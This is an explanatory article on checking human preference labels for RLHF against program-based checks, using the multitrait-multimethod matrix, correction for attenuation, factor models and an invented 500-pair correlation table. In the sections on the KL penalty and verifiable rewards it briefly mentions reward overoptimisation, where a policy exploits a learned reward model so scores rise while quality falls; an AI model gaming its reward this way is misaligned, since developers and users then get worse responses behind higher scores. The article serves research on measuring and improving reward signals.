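# Validating human preference labels against objective checks before training a reward model: the multitrait-multimethod approach

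## From human comparisons to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a statistical model to many such choices so that it can score any response, then train the language model to write responses that score well. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the purpose as bringing human preferences into training where an explicit reward function would be hard to write.

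The reward signal depends on what the human choices measure. Developers hope these choices reflect qualities such as correctness or clarity. A computer program can measure some of these qualities without relying on anyone's opinion, and developers can compare its measurements with the human choices before training a reward model. Psychologists have worked on such comparisons since the 1950s. One of their designs, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, shows the correlations among several qualities, each measured by several methods.

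### One comparison, followed through

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

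A preference label is a recorded human judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Raters often give more detail. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In the South African case, the chosen answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which difference led the participant to choose it. Lambert also points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong, in which case "chosen" marks the less bad one.

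The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model gives any response a numerical score, and developers train it on preference labels. It is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, written r here. The link between scores and choices comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats each response as having a hidden strength, which human choices reflect with some noise. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

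P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises the average, over all labels, of the following loss, which is small when the model assigned a high probability to the choice that the rater in fact made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer, which the participant chose, a score of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model gives the participant's choice a probability of σ(1.2), about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26 with natural logarithms. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69. If the participant had chosen the Zuma answer, the same two scores would have given a loss of 1.46, and training would have pushed them towards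 the opposite order. The loss is lower when the scores agree more strongly with the participant's choice, regardless of the participant's reasons or who the president is.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Lambert shows in deriving the loss that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would have worked equally well. A single score therefore means little by itself, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add in *RLBFF* that scores from such a model have no common calibration across prompts. Comparing reward scores with another measure therefore requires using responses to the same prompt.

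In the last step the developer trains the policy, which is the language model that is to obtain high scores from the reward model. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

maximise: average of r(prompt, response) − τ × KL(policy, reference model)

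The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates quality. With too much training against it, the score may keep rising while true quality falls, a failure called overoptimisation.

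Some developers use variants of this method. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels, still using Bradley and Terry's assumption. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that first reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses and then scores them. Training penalises the distance between its scores and the human ones. Both variants still use human judgments as the target, so any systematic error in the labels is also in the target.

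### What a program can check

An objective check is a program that scores responses without a rater's opinion. People still have to write the tests or supply the reference answers beforehand. *Nemotron 3 Nano* illustrates the range of checks in use, and Lambert and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) give more examples.

| Check | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Compares the final answer with a reference answer | Competition mathematics; multiple-choice science questions |
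| Unit tests | Runs the code on prepared inputs and compares the outputs | Programming problems with up to 50 tests each |
| Constraint checker | Looks for a formal property of the text | A poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with "g" |
| Schema match | Compares the structure of the output with a specification | Summaries in a prescribed data format |
| State comparison | Carries out the model's actions and compares the resulting database with the correct one | Sending emails and scheduling meetings in a simulated office |
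| Fact verification | Looks for a known fact in the response | The name of a country's president |

Each of these checks measures something narrower than the quality a developer uses it to assess. In NVIDIA's schema task, the model earns the full reward if its output fits the specification exactly and no reward otherwise, regardless of what the summary says. Answer matching can also reject correct answers. Wang and colleagues describe a program that rejects "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours".

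To avoid such errors, some developers use another language model to make the comparison. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes this method as more robust than string matching. It is a borderline case of an objective check. A model that decides whether two expressions name the same quantity is doing clerical work, but one that decides whether a response followed a subtle instruction is closer to a rater and may have a rater's biases. NVIDIA uses language models for that second task too.

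Many qualities have no objective check. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert asks which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Liu and colleagues likewise list helpfulness, safety and style as goals that checkable rewards do not directly encode. In the South African comparison, a program could look for the name Ramaphosa but could not determine whether the advice to consult recent sources was useful or a nuisance.

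### Why developers still collect labels

Where an objective check exists, a developer can skip the reward model and use the result of the check as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and it is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can, but concedes that this is mostly not possible for open-ended helpfulness.

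Coverage is thus one reason preference labels are still used. Another is that, even in mathematics and code, responses that pass the same check may differ in ways users care about. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to verify an outcome does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style or length. *G3PO* (2026) bases a training method on the same observation, ranking responses first by correctness and then using preferences to order them further.

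Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that recent general-purpose models with open weights train on both checkable rewards and rewards based on human feedback. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA ran a stage of training on checkable rewards, then a stage on human feedback, then checkable rewards again. NVIDIA trained the reward model for the middle stage on human judgments it had commissioned (HelpSteer3), votes by users of the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a human-feedback stage with the same data sources. The STEP3-VL-10B developers use checks for tasks with a known answer and a learned preference model for open-ended tasks.

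These reports show that developers still use human labels, but they are weaker evidence that anyone is still buying new ones, because the two NVIDIA models use the same pool of labels. On new labels, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The card does not give the number of labels or their weight in training.

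Labels from AI judges are a much cheaper alternative to human labels. For open-ended tasks, a language model can grade each response against a written list of criteria. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He estimates that a small contract for human data costs about $500,000, and he expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. At those prices, a buyer has good reason to check what the labels measure before training on them.

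### Stable scores and true scores

The simplest test of a set of labels is to collect some of them twice. This tests reliability, which is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. Validity is a separate property, the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is said to measure and supports the use people make of it. A trait is the quality being measured, such as the correctness of a response.

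A measure can give consistent scores and still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, cite an analysis of a test of skill in interpreting data. Its scores reflected reasoning, but they also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question said. A student with that habit would presumably bring it to a second sitting and get much the same misleading score, so repeating the test could not expose the error. For preference labels, the corresponding habit might be a taste for long answers, which Lambert lists among the known biases. A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

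Cronbach and Meehl called the attribute such a test is meant to measure a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". With preference labels, the attribute belongs to responses instead of people, but the difficulty is the same. Nobody can observe helpfulness directly, and no single criterion defines it to everyone's satisfaction. Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validity has to be investigated in this situation. The investigator states what the construct should and should not correlate with, then checks. In their invented example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. Those correlations alone would not rule out that the test measures academic ambition, but negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim make that implausible.

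Cronbach and Meehl caution that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to validate, so an objective check may be no more valid than the human labels it is compared with. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of warmth, and later trusted it over that sense because it gave more regular results. An objective check may come to be trusted over human judgments of correctness in the same way. Matching the reference answer comes close to being what "correct" means in arithmetic, but a program that passes fifty tests may still be incorrect. When two measures of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the fault lies in one of the measures or in how the construct is conceived.

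Suppose a developer has labels for many pairs of responses, and on the prompts with unit tests or reference answers, the raters mostly chose the response that passed. This agreement gives the developer some reason to trust the reward learned from those labels, even on prompts with no objective check. The same people worked under the same instructions throughout, and raters who notice a wrong sum may also notice a muddled explanation. But the same raters might choose differently if asked again, and training may lead the policy to produce kinds of responses that no rater ever saw.

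The agreement itself is also hard to interpret, because in the South African comparison the label agrees equally well with an answer match and with a rule that picks the longer response.

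## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a design for separating the possible reasons two measures agree. The investigator measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlation between every pair of measures.

### Trait and method in one score

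Campbell and Fiske call every test or rating scale a "trait-method unit". Some of its features are meant to represent the trait, while others belong to the procedure and would remain if the same procedure were used to measure a different trait. A questionnaire about honesty reflects honesty, but it may also reflect how readily people agree with any statement, as may a questionnaire about courtesy in the same format. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the procedure. It is systematic, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it.

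Psychologists first noticed method variance in the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression to make a rater's separate ratings more alike. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, which he considered unreasonably high. As Campbell and Fiske point out, he was relying on common sense about how high the correlation should be. With ratings alone, an investigator cannot tell whether the two traits actually go together or whether raters just treat them as if they did. The investigator can check by measuring both traits another way. If they then correlated close to zero, most of the 0.63 would probably come from the rating procedure.

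The matrix requires at least two traits and two methods. Using two methods on a single trait would leave the same gap as the South African comparison, which has no way to separate correctness from length.

The methods should also differ as much as possible. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Two groups of raters with the same instructions are close to the reliability end, while a rater and a computer program are nearer the validity end.

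### Mayo's ratings of intelligence and effort

One matrix in the 1959 paper compares human ratings with objective measures, as a comparison of preference labels with objective checks would. It uses data that G. D. Mayo published in 1956 on 166 people, with peer ratings of each person's intelligence and effort and an objective measure of each trait.

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Objective intelligence | Objective effort |
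|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Rated effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective intelligence | **0.46** | 0.29 | (not reported) | |
| Objective effort | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | (not reported) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two values in bold form the validity diagonal, where each correlation is between two methods' measurements of the same trait. The 0.66 and the 0.10 are each correlations between two traits measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske call this region the heterotrait-monomethod triangle, although with only two traits each triangle is a single cell. The remaining values, 0.46 and 0.29, are heterotrait-heteromethod correlations. They relate measures that share neither trait nor method, so they serve as controls for how strongly measures correlate for other reasons.

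Campbell and Fiske read a matrix by four criteria. The first, which provides convergent evidence, is that the values on the validity diagonal should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further study. In a sample of 166, any correlation above about 0.15 is significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.46 and 0.40 pass easily. By this criterion alone, people can judge both the intelligence and the effort of their peers.

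Each validity value must also exceed the control values in its row and column. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but they found that published measures frequently failed it. Mayo's ratings fail it too. The correlation between rated intelligence and objective effort is 0.46, which equals the validity value for intelligence and exceeds the validity value for effort, 0.40. Peers' ratings of intelligence therefore predicted measured effort better than their ratings of effort did.

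A measure should also correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. The objective measures meet this criterion, since both validity values are far above 0.10, the correlation between the two objective measures. The ratings do not, because rated intelligence correlates 0.66 with rated effort and only 0.46 with objective intelligence. The objective measures suggest that intelligence and effort were nearly unrelated in this group, but peers rated them as if they went together, as one would expect from a halo effect.

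The last criterion is that the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same whichever methods the investigator uses. If honesty correlates more with courtesy than with poise in ratings, it should do so in tests as well. The criterion requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them and so no pattern to compare. It therefore can't be applied to Mayo's data, which cover only two traits. The second, third and fourth criteria together provide the discriminant evidence.

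Campbell and Fiske call the result ambiguous. Mayo had argued that the ratings contained some valid information about each trait, and a weaker test, which Campbell and Fiske used on another data set, gives that view some support. The test compares the sum of the validity values with the sum of the controls. In Mayo's data these are 0.86 and 0.75. But the two validity values alone give far too favourable a picture, because a single general impression of each person could have produced much of both. If peers had simply noticed who did well, their ratings of intelligence and effort would each have correlated with both objective measures.

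Most of the other matrices in the paper look worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but each correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In a 1957 study, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude. The 0.64 correlation therefore may not reflect a general attitude to authority.

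Even good measures sometimes fail the matrix's tests. Campbell and Fiske's most favourable example came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, which is high for such data, but 0.48 with their ratings of talkativeness. The two traits overlap, and with 22 traits in the matrix, some exceptions will occur by chance. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted investigators to use a matrix to decide which measures to improve, and declined to propose a single summary statistic.

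### What the matrix leaves open

Campbell and Fiske expected many investigators to find no agreement between methods, and they offer three explanations. First, neither method may be adequate for measuring the trait. Second, one method may measure the trait while the second measures something else. A high correlation with a different trait, such as the one between rated intelligence and objective effort, may then give a clue to what the second method is measuring. Third, the trait may not be a single thing, so that each method measures behaviour specific to its own circumstances. In that case the investigator has to revise the concept, because better measures will not help.

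Two clearly distinct methods are enough to demonstrate convergence, but discriminant evidence is more limited because nobody can compare a measure with every other trait. Campbell and Fiske warn that an investigator can show only that a measure of trait A overlaps little with the particular measures of B and C in the matrix. In their example, social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but a measure of poise should also be distinguishable from a measure of leadership. A matrix that contains only easy comparisons will make a measure look better than it is. Campbell and Fiske also advise including some traits that should be unrelated, since high correlations between traits are hard to interpret when the traits are in fact related.

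A matrix is also hard to interpret when all its measures correlate with one another. One dataset in the paper comes from four tests, which cover mechanical or electrical knowledge using verbal or pictorial items. The psychologist P. E. Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor common to all four tests, a little over 21% from the form of the items, and a little over 11% from the subject matter. The general factor could be real competence, such as experience in a workshop, but it could also be motivation or skill at multiple-choice questions, which all the tests used. Campbell and Fiske saw no way to decide between these explanations without adding methods that differed more and traits that were less related.

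### Correcting for unreliability

Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, report three objections that other researchers soon raised to Campbell and Fiske's approach. First, Campbell and Fiske gave no way to quantify how well a matrix met the criteria. Second, they tacitly assumed that a method affects all traits equally, and that a method's effects are unrelated to the traits and to the effects of other methods. Third, their comparisons did not separate method variance from random error.

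Random error matters because it lowers every correlation in which a measure takes part. If Mayo's objective measure of effort was noisy, its correlation of 0.10 with objective intelligence is too low, and the contrast with 0.66 exaggerates the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske had told readers to bear the reliabilities in mind. Later critics proposed adjusting the whole matrix by a standard formula, the correction for attenuation:

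corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The result estimates how highly the two measures would correlate if neither contained random error. For Mayo's ratings, it is 0.66 / √(0.85 × 0.84), or about 0.78. It would have been close to 1 if peers had made no distinction between intelligence and effort, so they did distinguish the two, though not by much.

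The formula also shows that whether a rating passes the test can depend on the reliabilities missing from Mayo's table. Suppose the objective measure of intelligence had a reliability of 0.60 and the objective measure of effort 0.90. The two values of 0.46 in the column for rated intelligence would then become 0.64 for objective intelligence and 0.53 for objective effort, and the rating would pass instead of failing. If the two reliabilities were swapped, rated intelligence would correlate more highly with objective effort than with objective intelligence.

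The product of the two validity values is 0.46 × 0.40, or 0.184, and the product of the two controls is 0.46 × 0.29, or 0.133. Each product involves all four measures once, so correcting for unreliability would divide both by the same number. The validity product would therefore stay larger whatever the missing reliabilities are, which again supports Mayo's view, although a gap this size could arise by chance in a sample of 166.

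The correction deals only with random error. If a rater lets a general impression colour both ratings, the formula raises the correlation between them without removing this halo effect. The correction also doesn't adjust for a narrow sample. If the people in a study differ little in intelligence, every correlation that involves intelligence will be low, however good the measures are.

### Splitting scores into trait and method

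The simplest way to estimate method variance is to compare average correlations. Schmitt and Stults describe a study in which five raters scored employees on four aspects of performance. Correlations between different aspects scored by different raters averaged 0.29, which the researchers took as the share of variance due to a general factor. Different aspects scored by the same rater correlated 0.52 on average, and the researchers used the difference of 0.23 as a measure of the halo effect. The same aspect scored by different raters correlated 0.42 on average, and subtracting 0.29 left 0.13 as the share due to the specific traits.

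Mayo's table shows the weakness of this procedure. The controls average 0.375, and the two correlations within a method, 0.66 and 0.10, average 0.38. The estimated method effect is therefore almost zero, because the low correlation between the objective measures cancels the high one between the ratings. Schmitt and Stults note that the procedure assumes equal method variance throughout and gives no information about individual measures. A comparison of human labels with programs would probably violate that assumption, since there is little reason to expect both to have the same method effects.

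Another approach is to measure the general impression and remove it statistically. In a 1978 study that Schmitt and Stults review, Holzbach controlled for supervisors' overall ratings of their staff, and the average correlation among the specific ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.12. But this method treats everything in the overall rating as halo, and some employees may really be good at most things.

Factor models estimate separate effects for each measure. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, gives the equation of the best-known version, which in words is:

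score = constant + a × trait factor + b × method factor + error

The factors are unobserved quantities that vary between people, and the loadings a and b are how strongly the factors influence a particular measure. Maul stresses that a method factor is itself a characteristic of people. In a set of oral examinations, it might be skill at speaking, whatever subject is being tested.

Suppose every score has a variance of 1 and loads 0.6 on its trait and 0.6 on its method. Two traits correlate 0.2, and the method factors are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Scores for the same trait from two different methods then correlate 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Scores for the two traits from the same method correlate 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 because the traits are related, plus 0.6 × 0.6 because the method is shared, for a total of about 0.43. The scores therefore correlate more highly within a method than within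 a trait, even though half their systematic variance comes from the trait. Fitting the model means estimating the loadings from the observed correlations.

Mayo's table is too small for that, because it has six correlations and the full model for two traits and two methods has ten unknowns (eight loadings, one correlation between traits and one between methods). Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model often fails in practice. The estimation may not converge, or it may produce an impossible result, such as a negative variance. This has happened even with artificial data that researchers generated from the model itself.

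Part of the reason is the old ambiguity about the general factor. When the loadings are all about equal, an analyst can add a constant amount of shared variance to the traits, subtract the same amount from the methods, and get the same predicted correlations, so many different solutions fit equally well. Real loadings are seldom exactly equal, but they may be close enough to make the estimates unstable.

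Researchers have responded by simplifying the model. One variant forces the method factors to be uncorrelated. Another, the correlated-uniqueness model, drops the method factors and lets error terms correlate between measures that use the same method. Marsh and colleagues observe that such models are easier to estimate but restrict how method effects can appear, and that experts still disagree about which to use.

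The "methods minus one" model leaves out the factor for one method, which becomes the reference. The trait is then defined as the reference method measures it, and the remaining method factors capture how the other methods depart from the reference. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* (Hintz, Geiser and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a closely related model with parents' ratings of inattention in children. If the mother's rating, the reference, is 1 and the father's is 1.5, the method effect is 0.5. Using an objective check as the reference for human ratings, which might seem natural, would make any systematic error in the check part of the trait's definition.

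The choice of model should also depend on the kind of methods used. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* distinguishes interchangeable methods, such as several raters from one pool, from structurally different ones. It finds that researchers have often analyzed data from structurally different methods with a model that resembles one for interchangeable methods. A human rater and a test program are structurally different methods.

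Nearly all these models assume that method effects are unrelated to the level of the trait. Hintz and colleagues say researchers usually assume this for statistical convenience, and they give an example where it may be false. Children may find it easier to recognise that a classmate is outgoing than that a classmate prefers to be alone, so their ratings would be more accurate for outgoing classmates.

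### Testing the criteria on corrected correlations

Marsh and colleagues omit method factors and return to the 1959 criteria. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items and fit a model with one factor per combination. The model separates random error in the items from what the items have in common, so the correlations between the factors are corrected for unreliability. The criteria can then be tested statistically. For instance, an analyst can subtract the average control value from the average validity value and calculate a standard error for the difference. According to Marsh and colleagues, such models rarely have trouble converging.

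Marsh and colleagues' example uses an international survey of 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The survey covers five traits (self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement) in each of five school subjects, and the subjects take the place of methods. The same trait in two different subjects correlated 0.43 on average. That was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. To check the criterion about patterns, they listed the correlations among the traits in one subject and correlated that list with the list for another. All the results were 0.83 or higher.

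The interpretation of these data also depends on what the investigator calls a method. Students' self-concept in mathematics correlated 0.51 with their self-concept in physics and 0.35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 is evidence that self-concept is a distinct trait. If a researcher treats mathematics as the trait instead, the same difference is evidence against mathematics being a distinct trait. Campbell and Fiske had remarked that one investigator's unwanted response habit may be what another wants to measure. Similarly, one developer may regard a preference for cautious answers as a bias in the labels, while another may regard it as part of what makes a response good.

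The achievement scores correlated between 0.68 and 0.82 across the five subjects, so they agree very well as measures of one general trait but barely distinguish subjects such as physics and biology. The correction for error is also weakest for these scores because achievement, like aspirations, had only one indicator per subject. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators per factor and a sample of more than 200. Because the other four traits were all self-reported by students, the example does not test how well the framework handles human judgments alongside an independent measure.

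### When neither source is free of error

*Evaluating the Quality of Survey and Administrative Data with Generalized Multitrait-Multimethod Models* (Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) addresses a problem much closer to that of labels and checks. Survey answers and official records both contain errors, but researchers have often tested the answers by assuming the records were correct, or the reverse. An earlier study cited in the paper estimated that 24% of the variance in Dutch official records of hourly wages was random error.

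Oberski and colleagues treat the survey and the records as two methods and the true values as unobserved traits. As in the factor models, each recorded value depends on the true value, on a method factor that it shares with other values from the same source, and on random error. The model is "generalized" because the relation between true and recorded values need not be a straight line. Measures can also be categorical, which would suit a unit test that a response either passes or fails, and the kinds of error can differ between groups of cases. The basic form of the model requires two sources and at least three traits.

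The application used German data on income from full-time, part-time and "marginal" (very low-paid) employment. About 2,300 people agreed to let the researchers link their survey answers to the records of the Federal Employment Agency. The records measured income from full-time and marginal jobs better, but the survey measured part-time income better, possibly because the rules for reporting part-time work had changed in 2011. The survey answers showed strong method effects and the records showed none. The model also assigned about 5% of cases to a group whose recorded values had no relation to their true income. If Oberski and colleagues had taken the records as the standard, they would have blamed the survey for disagreements about part-time income that came partly from errors in the records.

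*Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same general design to smartphone use, comparing survey answers with data from the phones. It measured five topics with five methods, three of which were survey scales.

Without an error-free standard, the basic model has to assume that the two sources' method effects are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Oberski and colleagues tested the model in 294 artificial scenarios in which one or both of these assumptions could be false. Dependence between the two methods did little harm to the estimates. Dependence between traits and methods did more, especially to the estimated relations among the traits, but the errors became serious only when this dependence was strong. They recommend samples of at least 500 linked cases. Even with a sample that large, if both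 sources make the same mistake about the same trait, the model's estimate of the true value will include that mistake.

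## Building the matrix for preference data

Mayo's matrix used measurements of 166 people, whereas a matrix for preference data uses measurements of pairs of responses, with human raters as one method and objective checks as the other. No published study appears to have filled in such a matrix before training a reward model on the labels, so the design below combines parts that researchers have used separately.

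### Scoring a pair of responses

Every score in the matrix is a difference between two responses to one prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the number of minutes in three and a half hours, in one sentence. Response A gives the right answer, 210, but takes three sentences and 30 words. Response B gives 205 in one sentence of 8 words. An answer match scores A as 1 and B as 0, a difference of +1 for correctness. A constraint checker scores them 0 and 1 for following the one-sentence instruction, a difference of −1. If concision is measured as negative word count, the difference is −22. A rater using a 5-point scale might give A 5 and B 2 for correctness, a difference of +3, and 4 and 3 for following the instruction, a difference of +1. The rater's difference for the instruction has the opposite sign to the checker's, perhaps because A's correct answer made the rater see the whole response more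 favorably.

Differences between paired responses suit preference data because a reward model learns only from those differences. Taking differences also removes whatever the two responses share. Hard prompts may draw answers that are both long and wrong, so length and error could correlate across individual responses even if no rater cared about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) deals with this problem in the PRISM data by comparing responses only within a conversation, where the participant and the prompt stay the same.

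Which response counts as A is arbitrary. Swapping the two reverses the sign of every score for that pair but leaves the product of any two scores unchanged. A developer can therefore compute each correlation from the products, without first subtracting averages:

correlation = sum of (x × y) / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

Here x and y are two of the scores for a pair, and the sums run over all pairs. The order of the responses on the rater's screen still matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order rules out the latter explanation, but it doesn't remove any bias towards the later response. Such a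 bias could raise the correlations among ratings, because a rater who favours the second response may favour it on every quality.

Raters can score each response separately, with the developer subtracting the scores afterward, or they can compare the two responses directly on each quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses the first method on HelpSteer2, treating a one-point gap in helpfulness as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Subtraction loses small differences. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

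Direct comparison avoids that loss. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs described in *ResponseRank* (2025), four annotators per pair gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that AI judges disagreed much less about which systems were better when they compared two systems' answers than when they scored each answer alone. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so randomizing the order matters more with direct comparison.

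### Qualities that people and programs can both judge

Raters must also judge each quality separately, because a single "overall better" vote cannot fill a matrix. The vote is one measure by one method, and no objective check measures "better" as a whole, so there is no matching measure to pair it with on the validity diagonal. Correlating the vote with several checks would show which checkable qualities go with winning, but not whether raters can tell those qualities apart.

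Each trait also needs an objective check, which excludes tone and creativity. Reasonable choices are correctness, checked by answer matching or unit tests; constraint following, checked by a constraint checker; and concision, checked by word count. The raters' instructions should define each trait as the check measures it. Under the guidelines described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators judging code were told to consider comments and coding style, which don't affect whether a program passes its tests. A low correlation between such judgments and unit test results might come from the instructions, so the developer could learn little from it about how well the raters recognise working code.

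The closest existing study to this design shows how much the results depend on the choice of checks. PRISM participants rated the response they had chosen on seven qualities, including factuality, helpfulness and safety. For each quality, Chen and colleagues designed a measure that a program could compute from the text, then related the ratings to the difference between the chosen response and the others on that measure. With twelve text measures in one regression, the coherence measure had a standardised coefficient of 0.09 for perceived coherence, but the factuality measure had only 0.01 for perceived factuality. Length, which they had not intended as a measure of any of the seven qualities, had a coefficient of 0.09 for perceived factuality.

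The study's apparent failure of both convergence and discrimination is stronger evidence against the text measures than against the raters. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, so it could not distinguish a true figure from a false one. The participants also rated only the responses they liked best, so there are no difference scores for the human ratings.

### Keeping the methods independent

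Campbell and Fiske advised investigators to choose methods that they have no prior reason to believe share method variance. For preference data, this means that raters do not see the check results and nobody writes the checks from the labels. The study of trainee psychologists broke this rule because assessment staff rated the trainees after seeing the ratings by the trainees' teammates. For assertiveness, the staff and teammate ratings correlated 0.71, while the teammate ratings and self-ratings, which were made independently, correlated 0.46. Campbell and Fiske thought the staff's access to the teammate ratings was one of several reasons for the closer agreement.

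Raters and checks can also share information in less visible ways. The HelpSteer3 annotators could search the internet to check facts. If a fact check's reference answer comes from the same web page an annotator used, both methods will repeat any error on that page. A rater who runs the code in a response is also doing part of the unit test. This probably improves the rating, but its agreement with the tests is then weak evidence about raters who only read the code.

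A developer who tries ten formulas for concision and keeps the one that best matches the ratings will get an inflated validity value, as will one who discards checks that disagree with raters. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared several text measures with human ratings before using them, and set aside a count of refusal phrases because it correlated −0.42 with rated guardedness. That was reasonable because the study tested whether models describe their own behaviour accurately, and human ratings were the main standard. In a test of the ratings themselves, the same step would discard evidence of disagreement. Developers should finalize the checks before looking at the labels, or adjust them on a separate set of pairs.

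The checks should also be independent of one another. Campbell and Fiske criticised a personality inventory that counted the same item in several scales, because an error in that item then affected all of them. An answer-matching check has a similar defect if it marks a response wrong because bad formatting keeps it from finding the answer. Correctness and constraint following would then correlate partly because bad formatting lowers both scores.

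### An invented example with 500 pairs

Suppose a developer collects 500 pairs, and one rater per pair judges correctness (c), constraint following (f) and concision (k). H stands for a human rating and O for an objective check, so Hc is the human rating of correctness and Oc is the result of the answer match. The numbers below are invented.

| | Hc | Hf | Hk | Oc | Of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
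| Hf | 0.62 | | | | |
| Hk | 0.35 | 0.38 | | | |
| Oc | **0.42** | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Of | 0.44 | **0.48** | 0.12 | 0.15 | |
| Ok | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The bold values form the validity diagonal. With 500 independent pairs, the standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√500, or about 0.04 for these three values. All three are far above zero, which is convergent evidence for every trait. Concision also passes the discriminant tests easily. Its validity value of 0.55 is well above the highest correlation between concision under one method and a different trait under the other (0.12), and above the correlation between rated concision and rated constraint following (0.38).

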